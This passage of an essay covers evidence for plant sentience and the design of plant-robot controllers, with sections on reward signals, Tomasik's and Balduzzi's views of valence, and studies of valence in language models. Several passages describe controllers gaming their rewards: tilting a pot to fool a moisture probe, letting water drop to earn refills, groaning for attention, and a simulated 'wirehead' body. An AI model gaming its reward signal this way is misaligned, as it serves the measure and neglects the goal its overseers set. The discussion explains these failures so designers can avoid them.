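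It is unclear what this idea adds to a description of the signals. Forsman and Jussila say that researchers can test it by measuring electrical signals, but botanists already measure these and explain them without referring to emotion. Forsman and Jussila also describe "kinetic emotional energy" moving through the plant, but they don't say how it would differ from the ordinary energy of ions and sap. Their source for electrical measurements of emotion in people is Cleve Backster, a lie-detector specialist whose results on plants nobody could reproduce.

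One part of the proposal could be made testable. Forsman and Jussila cite a distinction between a reflex, which ties one response to one stimulus, and an emotion, which prepares several possible responses while the organism gathers more information. If a plant had something like core affect, we should be able to predict much of its behaviour from two numbers, one for how good or bad its condition was and one for how activated it was. A botanist could expose plants to drought, heat, salt and insects, measure their growth, leaf pores and defences, and check whether two numbers predict the results better than a model with a separate pathway for each stress.

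The paper itself cites evidence that fits many specialised pathways better than a single underlying mood. When several stresses occur together, they produce distinct patterns of signals, including some that researchers once took to be general stress responses. Even if two numbers did predict everything, that would be evidence only of functional valence. Forsman and Jussila say explicitly that their plant emotion does not involve feeling, so they can't be cited in support of sentience.

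### How much should one result count?

A marker is stronger evidence of feeling when fewer unfeeling organisms have it, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose we start by giving peas a 1 per cent chance of feeling anything. Peas then pass a test that 80 per cent of feeling organisms and 40 per cent of unfeeling ones would pass. This raises the chance to only about 2 per cent. If just 4 per cent of unfeeling organisms would pass, the chance would rise to about 17 per cent.

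To judge whether a test detects feeling, we need to know how often organisms that feel nothing would pass it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities included plants and microbes as comparison cases in its table of possible signs of sentience in invertebrates. If bacteria feel nothing but show a certain feature, finding that feature in a bee is weak evidence that the bee feels. This comparison is sensible for bees, but it would be circular to assume that plants feel nothing and then use the same table to decide whether they feel. Better comparison cases for plants would be severed spinal cords, strips of leaf skin in a dish, and human kidney cells. All of these respond in surprisingly complex ways, and hardly anyone thinks they feel.

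If peas failed the stricter test, that would also be informative, and the 1 per cent chance would fall to about 0.2 per cent. But if the experiment would detect the ability only one time in ten, failure would leave the chance at about 0.9 per cent. Markel's experiment was closer to this second case because the peas responded so weakly to the light. A null result deserves weight only if the experimenter has shown that the plants detected both stimuli and could have made the response.

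Birch challenges those who believe in plant sentience either to produce results comparable to those that changed opinion about invertebrates, or to find a structure in plants comparable to an insect's central complex. The most persuasive behavioural result would be a plant that learned a new way to avoid damage, then learned a different one when the first stopped working. The evidence would be stronger still if a drug removed this ability while the plant's wound signals and simple bending continued. There would be more reason to doubt plant sentience if good experiments on several species found no learning from outcomes, and if botanists could explain each apparently clever response by cells acting locally.

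No experiment could rule out a feeling that has no effect on what the plant does. But such a feeling could not explain any of the behaviour that defenders of plant feeling cite, so that behaviour would not be evidence for it.

### What a small chance would matter

Even a small chance of suffering might matter if enough organisms were involved. Suppose a grass plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to feel, and that if it can, cutting it is a hundredth as bad as hurting a hen. Cutting a million grass plants would then be as bad, in expectation, as hurting one hen. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, it would take a billion plants. Nobody has evidence that favours one of these probabilities over the other, so the result depends mostly on which probability is assumed.

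Birch has a different rule for deciding when to take precautions. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility and is rich enough to identify what might harm it. Bees, crabs and octopuses qualify. Snails and nematode worms are "investigation priorities", meaning further research could plausibly make them candidates. He puts plants and single-celled organisms in neither category.

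Identifying what would harm an organism is especially important for plants. Grass grows from near the ground and survives mowing, so even if it felt something, we would not know whether mowing was painful, pleasant or neither. Concern for plants would not be a reason to eat meat instead, because farm animals usually eat far more plants than people would need to eat in their place.

Gagliano argues that evidence of plant cognition raises questions about the welfare of plants. Taiz and colleagues reply that whether plants are conscious is a scientific question, not an ethical one, though they agree that people should protect biodiversity. They are right that our concern for forests can't make trees conscious. But how much evidence we should require before changing how we treat an organism is partly an ethical question. A forest may also deserve protection whether or not its trees feel anything.

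## How should these distinctions guide the design of artificial organisms?

An engineer decides which signals an artificial organism will have, rather than inferring them from behaviour as a botanist must with a plant. In *How to build an artificially intelligent plant*, Bach gives a five-step design for adding a computer, sensors and some means of moving to a living plant.

### Bach's five steps

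Bach first looks for something a plant would do better if it could think. A plant that follows gradients grows towards the lighter side of a dim corner, even if there is a sunny windowsill behind the bookcase. With wheels and a camera, it could map the room's light, temperature and draughts, learn how they change during the day, and move from one good place to the next. But the plant may not benefit. Somebody could move it to the windowsill instead, and leaves that grew in shade can scorch in full sun, so a plant that always moves to the brightest spot could do worse than one that stays where it is.

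The second step is to add processes that act when the plant's own regulation fails. In Bach's design, the controller detects when the plant leaves its safe range, checks whether it is recovering by itself, and looks for a helpful action if it isn't. This check matters because many plants droop on a hot afternoon and recover by evening. Plants also droop when their soil is waterlogged and their roots run short of oxygen. A controller that watered the plant whenever it drooped would worsen the waterlogging, detect more drooping, and water it again.

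Bach wants two kinds of sensor, one for the plant's well-being and one for its stress, by which he means the resources it is using for regulation. Someone in a cold room may have a normal body temperature only because she is shivering. Likewise, a plant's leaves may hold enough water only because their pores have closed, in which case the plant is making little sugar. A water sensor alone would not detect this. A stress sensor alone would be worse, because a dead plant uses no resources for regulation, so a controller that only minimised stress would score best once the plant had died.

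Explicit goals come third. The controller represents states that would be better or worse for the plant, and chooses which to pursue based on the ways to reach them, how likely those are to work and what drawbacks they have. A goal can fail to match what the plant needs. If the goal is "be at the fountain" instead of "have enough water", the plant may wait all day beside a fountain that is switched off.

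The fourth step is to make the controller's reward rise and fall with the plant's condition. This is difficult because the controller has access only to sensor readings. Suppose the moisture probe is on the left side of the pot and the controller can tilt the pot. Tilting it to the left would collect water around the probe and produce a high reading, while the roots on the right dry out.

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) describes a similar failure in a computer model of a body with an energy reserve and tissue that injuries damage. The body learns how strongly injury signals should raise or lower its activity. When the learning rule favoured what kept the body going, the body learned to rest and guard the injured part. When the rule favoured responsiveness itself, including the part that the injury signals control, the body learned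 to become more active everywhere after an injury. Its energy reserve soon collapsed, and it lost the tissue. Balduzzi calls this body a wirehead, a common term for a system that drives its own reward signal and neglects what the signal stands for.

A reward can also go wrong when the sensor is accurate. If the designer rewards every rise in the plant's water and ignores every fall, the controller gets nothing for keeping the water at 0.8, but gets 0.4 each time it lets the water drop to 0.4 and refills it. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) gives a similar example, in which an agent rewarded for escaping injury learns to look for danger. Penalising each fall as much as an equal rise is rewarded would remove this incentive. The tilted pot needs a different remedy. The designer could check the controller against something it can affect only through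 the plant, such as new growth over a month, and leave that measure out of the reward.

In the last step, Bach adds goals that come from outside the plant. A plant that moves around an office shouldn't block the view between two people who are talking, and it may need to ask for help when its food runs out. Bach suggests that it could light up a corner at night when it is well, and flash or groan when it is not. He wants all this to serve the plant, but people and plants can need the same spot by the window, so the designer has to decide in advance who gets it. If people bring water whenever they hear the groaning, a controller that learns from reward may also groan when the plant needs nothing.

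### One thirsty plant, five controllers

Suppose a potted plant stands on a motorised cart at one end of a flat. It is six in the evening, and the plant's water level is 0.4 on a scale where 1 is full. The fountain at the other end of the flat runs only from eight to nine in the morning. The plant loses 0.02 an hour with its pores open and 0.01 with them closed, and a level below 0.2 damages its leaves.

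When a plant with only a regulator is dry, its pores close and its cart rolls towards damper air. In the evening no part of the flat is damper than the rest, so the cart stays where it is. By eight in the morning the plant's water is at 0.26, whereas with open pores it would have fallen to 0.12. The fountain comes on, but its damp air doesn't reach the plant at the far end of the flat, so the plant keeps drying, and its behaviour would be the same after a hundred such mornings.

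With **reinforcement**, a rise in the plant's water makes the cart more likely to repeat what it just did when it is next in the same situation. If it happens to roll towards the sound of splashing and the plant gets water, it will roll towards that sound more often, although nobody designed it to treat splashing as a signal for water. It can then find the fountain from the far end of the flat, which the first version could not do. But the sound alone triggers this habit, so the cart also leaves the morning sun for the fountain when the plant is nearly full.

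**With urges and action selection.** The third version gives each need an urge equal to its shortfall. On the dry morning, the urge for water is 0.74. If the plant's light is at 0.5, the urge for light is 0.5, so the cart goes to the fountain. On another morning the water is at 0.9, so the urge for water is only 0.1, and the cart stays in the sun despite the splashing. The designer also needs a rule for switching, because a cart that always followed the larger urge would leave the fountain as soon as the urge for water fell just below the urge for light, dry out a little on the way, and turn back. One solution is to let the cart finish drinking unless another urge exceeds the urge for water by at least 0.2.

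**With episodic memory.** The fourth version records the time and place of each visit, what its sensors detected and what happened. One record is of a running fountain at half past eight in the morning, and another is of a dry basin at seven in the evening. The cart therefore stays put this evening, and tomorrow it can set off even if a closed door muffles the splashing. The third version could also learn the fountain's hours if it had a clock and enough visits. Single records are more clearly useful when something happens that the designer didn't anticipate. Suppose the fountain was once off at half past eight, and there was a mop bucket beside it. The next time the camera detects a bucket there, the cart can match the scene to that one record and skip the trip.

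**With goals.** The battery is at 30 per cent, and the trip to the fountain and back uses 40 per cent. A charge of 30 per cent is too high to create an urge to charge, so the fourth version would set off in the morning and get stuck on the way back. The fifth version starts from its goal, a watered plant back in its place tomorrow, and works backwards. It needs at least 40 per cent by eight, so it goes to the charger this evening, even though it has no urge to charge and charging does nothing for the plant now. It can avoid getting stuck on its first trip, whereas the fourth version might avoid it only after getting stuck once.

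### A robot that grows and a plant that drives

The robot FiloBot grows roughly the way a climbing plant's shoot does. *A growing soft robot with climbing plant–inspired adaptive behaviors for navigation* (Del Dottore, Mondini and colleagues, 2024) describes a robotic head that melts plastic filament and lays it down in rings, pushing itself forward as its stem lengthens by a few millimetres a minute. It bends by printing thicker layers on one side.

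In each cycle, the robot's head measures the blue light from every direction, treats each reading as an arrow of that length pointing in that direction, and adds the arrows. The robot grows in the direction of the sum, and the sum's length divided by the total light sets how sharply it bends. For example, if the reading is 6 on the window side and 2 on each of the other three sides, the arrows add up to 4 towards the window. The total is 12, so the robot bends at a third of its maximum rate. If all four readings were 3, the arrows would cancel and it would grow straight on.

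FiloBot has similar rules for growing upwards and for growing towards the shade of leaves, which absorb red light but little far-red. If it keeps turning sideways relative to gravity, it coils around a post as a bean does. It doesn't use a map or plan a path. When the experimenters suddenly moved it 38 minutes into a run, it grew upwards again without a special recovery procedure.

All of this uses error signals, because FiloBot corrects its present direction and would do the same on its next run. Unlike a vine, which starves if it never reaches the light, FiloBot gets its power through a cable and grows towards the light only because engineers chose that rule. It doesn't select its own actions either. Science Times' *Autonomous Soft Robot Navigates Disaster Zones With Plant-Inspired Adaptive Behaviors* (2024) reports that the robot could not yet switch between behaviours by weighing light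 against gravity. FiloBot is therefore at the bottom of Bach's ladder, which doesn't measure how well a machine crosses gaps and rubble.

Elowan, which Harpreet Sareen built at the MIT Media Lab in 2018, combines a living plant with a wheeled base. Electrodes pick up the plant's electrical signals, and when a lamp beside it comes on, the base rolls towards the light. Sareen decided what the wheels do when a signal arrives, so the base adds a faster movement to a response the plant already had, though people often describe Elowan as a plant that drives itself.

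Reversing the connection between the plant's signals and the wheels would test whether the plant learns from outcomes. An ordinary electrical response to light would stay the same even if the wheels carried the plant away from the light each time, so the plant would keep rolling into the dark. If its signals gradually changed so that it got back to the light, and changed again when the experimenter restored the original connection, that would be evidence of learning. A second plant on a base that copied the first one's movements would serve as a control.

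### When is a reward signal pleasure or pain?

A rise in water works as a reward for the second version of the cart, so the cart has functional pleasure if pleasure is only a positive reinforcement signal. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, lists 13 conditions that researchers have linked to felt pleasure and pain. One, from the neuroscientist Ben Seymour, is that pain is an internal signal for reinforcement learning. The cart comes close to meeting that condition, but not most of the others.

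Campero finds four roles of valence that recur across the literature: it motivates, it makes unlike things comparable, it leads the subject to act on the experience itself, and the subject experiences it as its own. The third version of the cart arguably has the first two, since its urges for water and light compete on one scale. Someone who takes a painkiller for a headache shows the third role. The controller that tilts its pot does something similar, because it changes the signal and leaves the plant short of water. Hardly anyone would conclude that the controller feels thirst, so acting on one's own signals is not enough for feeling either.

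Tomasik, who has written at length about suffering in simple minds, argues that even the reinforcement learners of 2014 deserved a very small amount of moral concern. He points to a close parallel with animal brains. Many learning programs compute a prediction error:

error = reward + discount × expected later reward − reward expected before

If the program predicts a reward of 0.2 from a visit to the fountain, but the cart gets 0.3 and the program predicts no further reward, the error is 0.1, and the program raises its estimate. Short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain follow the same pattern. Tomasik thinks the reward term is a better candidate for pleasure than this error, because after training the dopamine burst comes when a cue signals the reward, while most of the pleasure comes with the reward itself.

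He also holds that sentience comes in degrees. Any single operation in a brain looks trivial, he says, and feeling depends on how many work together, so losing one does not end it. A simple learning program would then have a trace of what animals have. He suggests that a fruit fly might matter thousands of times more than such a program per update, but he admits he made up the number. Since a computer can run thousands of updates in the time the fly takes for one, the programs on a student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect.

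The comparison with a symphony is doubtful. A radio with half its parts missing usually goes silent instead of playing at half volume, and nobody knows whether feeling is more like the orchestra or the radio. Tomasik also argues that even someone who thinks feeling is all-or-nothing should give these programs some chance of feeling. That is fair, but the chance could be too small to matter in practice.

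A common reply is that a reward is only a number used in training, and one of Tomasik's examples supports this. Suppose a program gets −1 for reaching a dry fountain and 0 for reaching a running one, and the programmer adds 5 to both rewards, making them 4 and 5. If the program always runs for the same number of steps, it makes the same choices as before, and it would be absurd to say that adding 5 ended its suffering. (If the program could end its own run, the sign would matter, because a program that only ever lost points would do best to stop early.) Tomasik concludes that the difference between pleasure and pain can't lie in the sign alone. He finds it more plausible that it lies in whether the agent seeks a state or tries to get away from it, though he admits that these can be hard to separate, since an agent going to the running fountain is both seeking water and getting away from dryness.

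The reply is strongest when the working machine has no reward signal, as when a programmer uses rewards to adjust a controller in the factory and then sells it with its settings fixed. It is weaker for the cart, which computes its reward from its own sensors and keeps learning every morning. The cart's reward does one of the jobs that pleasure does in animals, though whether anything feels it remains open.

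### Does valence need a body that can fail?

Balduzzi would look at what the signal means for the system's survival. He proposes that valence occurs only in self-sustaining systems, which run down towards a state where they can no longer respond unless they do something about it. Such a system must also be a single subject, and it must have internal signals of how it is doing. Feeling good is then registering, through those signals, that one is moving away from the end, and feeling bad is registering that one is getting closer. In simplified form:

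valence = rate of change of log(responsiveness), counting only changes that come through internal signals

The logarithm measures proportional changes. Suppose an organism's responsiveness is water / (water + 0.5). Raising its water from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies its responsiveness by 2.25, while raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 does so by only 1.08. On the log scale, the first drink has about ten times the effect of the second, which fits the common experience that water is most welcome when you are very thirsty.

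The restriction to internal signals is meant to explain why some damage goes unfelt. Brain tissue has no receptors for damage, so a stroke can destroy part of the brain painlessly. In one simulation, Balduzzi blocked the signal that indicates the energy reserve. The reserve ran down exactly as before, but valence, by his definition, stayed at zero. When he instead set the signal to indicate half the true reserve, the model "felt" hunger although its reserve was not depleted. These results illustrate the definition but don't test it, because he built the routes that the theory distinguishes into the model.

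On this view, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no valence. Their power comes through cables, and they neither affect the supply nor register it. Balduzzi also excludes a robot that recharges its own battery but runs at full strength until the battery cuts out. If a signal of its charge smoothly lowered its responsiveness as the battery drained, and it had learned to recharge, the robot would be self-sustaining. It might then have valence, depending on whether it was also a single subject.

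This makes valence depend heavily on an engineering detail. A robot vacuum cleaner that slowed down gradually as its battery emptied could come much closer to valence than one that ran at full speed until it stopped, although most people would say only that the first was better designed. Steady pain is a second difficulty. Balduzzi defines valence as a rate, so a constant signal should not be felt, and he accepts that pain that persists while its signals stay constant would be evidence against his definition.

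A living plant seems to pass the part of the test that machines fail. It loses water, its responses fail if it loses too much, and hormones such as abscisic acid signal the shortage and change what it does. If it had valence, its feelings would concern its water and sugar, and the cart's reward number would be irrelevant to them. But the plant would still have to be a single subject, and Balduzzi's companion theory of what makes something a single subject is provisional. The view is useful to a designer mainly because it draws attention to what the machine itself could lose, and the computer is not at risk when the potted plant dries out.

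### What researchers found in language models

Language models have no bodies, but researchers can inspect and change their internal activity much more easily than an animal's. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) examines three studies that report something like functional valence in these models.

In the first study, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about 171 emotions and extracted a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. The main dimension along which the patterns differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. In the second, Ren and colleagues showed 56 models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier. The answers were fairly consistent. When models could end a conversation, they tended to end the ones they ranked lower more often, though this tendency was much clearer in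 some models than in others. In the third, Han and colleagues trained a small model on a maze in which one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. The model's internal patterns for the two emojis were almost opposite. Amplifying the penalty pattern made the model keep interrupting and questioning its own reasoning, and refuse more requests.

Williams accepts that all three studies found internal states that come in positive and negative forms, vary in strength, and arise before anyone asks about them. He considers these weak requirements. A belief that something is valuable could meet them, and so could an actor's grasp of a character's mood. He therefore turns to what valence does in people and animals:

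- It motivates them to get more of something or less of it. The option to end a conversation comes closest to a test of this, but models may simply have learned which conversations are inappropriate. None of the studies tested whether a model acts to change its own state, as someone with a headache does.
- It may let them compare unlike options. A later study by Gilg and colleagues found that amplifying one internal pattern changed which task a model chose. But removing the pattern left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and amplifying it had no effect in a larger model.
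- It belongs to whoever has it. The Anthropic researchers found that the model used the same patterns for its own replies, for the user and for characters in stories, which counts against this.
- It biases attention, memory and judgement, as when shaken honeybees treat an ambiguous smell as bad news. None of the three studies looked for such effects.

Williams concludes that the evidence doesn't establish functional valence in language models and the question remains wide open. Researchers used the terms "emotion", "happier" and "welfare" from the start of these studies, and have since run only some of the tests that would justify them.

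*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) addresses the broader question of whether such systems are conscious. The model combines 13 views of consciousness, ranging from scientific theories to informal attitudes, with a list of 206 properties. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have properties such as an internal model of itself, while the researchers fill in the obvious ones, such as whether it is made of carbon compounds. For each view, the model calculates how much these answers raise or lower the probability that the system is conscious. It then averages the results, giving more weight to views that experts find more plausible.

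The evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and some of the 13 views favoured it. The evidence was much stronger against consciousness in ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn a user's words into questions. It favoured consciousness strongly in chickens and very strongly in humans. Shiller and colleagues urge particular caution about the exact probabilities. Their comparison is more useful than the numbers, but it covers models that are now old and concerns consciousness in general rather than pleasure or pain.

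A checklist like this could mislead someone assessing a plant with a computer attached. The plant is made of carbon compounds and the computer may have a model of itself, so the pair would get credit for both properties even though neither part has both. An assessor should score the parts separately first, and count them as one system only if they affect each other closely enough to justify it.

### What to build and what to write down

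Designers should add only the rungs that the task needs. The thirsty plant could manage without learning, memory or goals if somebody placed it near the fountain under a lamp and fitted a small tank that filled each morning and dripped for the rest of the day. Each further rung adds a new way to fail. Reinforcement makes the tilted pot possible, competing urges can make the cart waver, an outdated record can send it to where the fountain used to be, and a badly described goal can keep it waiting there. Leaving out unnecessary learning also fits Tomasik's advice, which borrows from the rules for animal experiments. He suggests replacing reinforcement learners where other programs would do, using fewer of them, and training them with rewards instead of punishments. The last suggestion is the least convincing, given his own example of adding a constant. The other two take little effort, so they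 are reasonable precautions even for someone who thinks the risk is tiny.

It also helps to record which rungs a machine has, so that nobody has to guess from its behaviour or its name. Such a record might look like this:

| | FiloBot | Elowan's base | Second version of the cart | Fifth version of the cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects deviations | yes, in its direction of growth | no, it has a fixed response to the plant's signals | yes | yes |
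| Learns from outcomes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Has competing urges | no | no | no | yes |
| Remembers single events | no | no | no | yes |
| Plans towards goals | no | no | no | yes |
| What its reward measures | it has none | it has none | rises in the probe's reading | rises in the probe's reading |

The last row is there because of the tilted pot. An engineer would know where to look for trouble from "rises in the probe's reading" but not from "the plant's happiness." The record should also state whether the machine keeps learning after it leaves the workshop, and which of its parts runs down if it does nothing.

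Designers need to take the same care with names. Tomasik describes a program that checks whether a variable called "mood" contains the word "happy" or "sad", and then prints "smile" or "cry". Renaming the variable "x" wouldn't change how the program works, so the name can't be evidence of a feeling. The same goes for "reward", "pain" and "stress" in the potted plant's software. The groans that Bach would have the plant make when it leaves its safe range aren't evidence either, because a programmer could attach the same groans to a thermostat.
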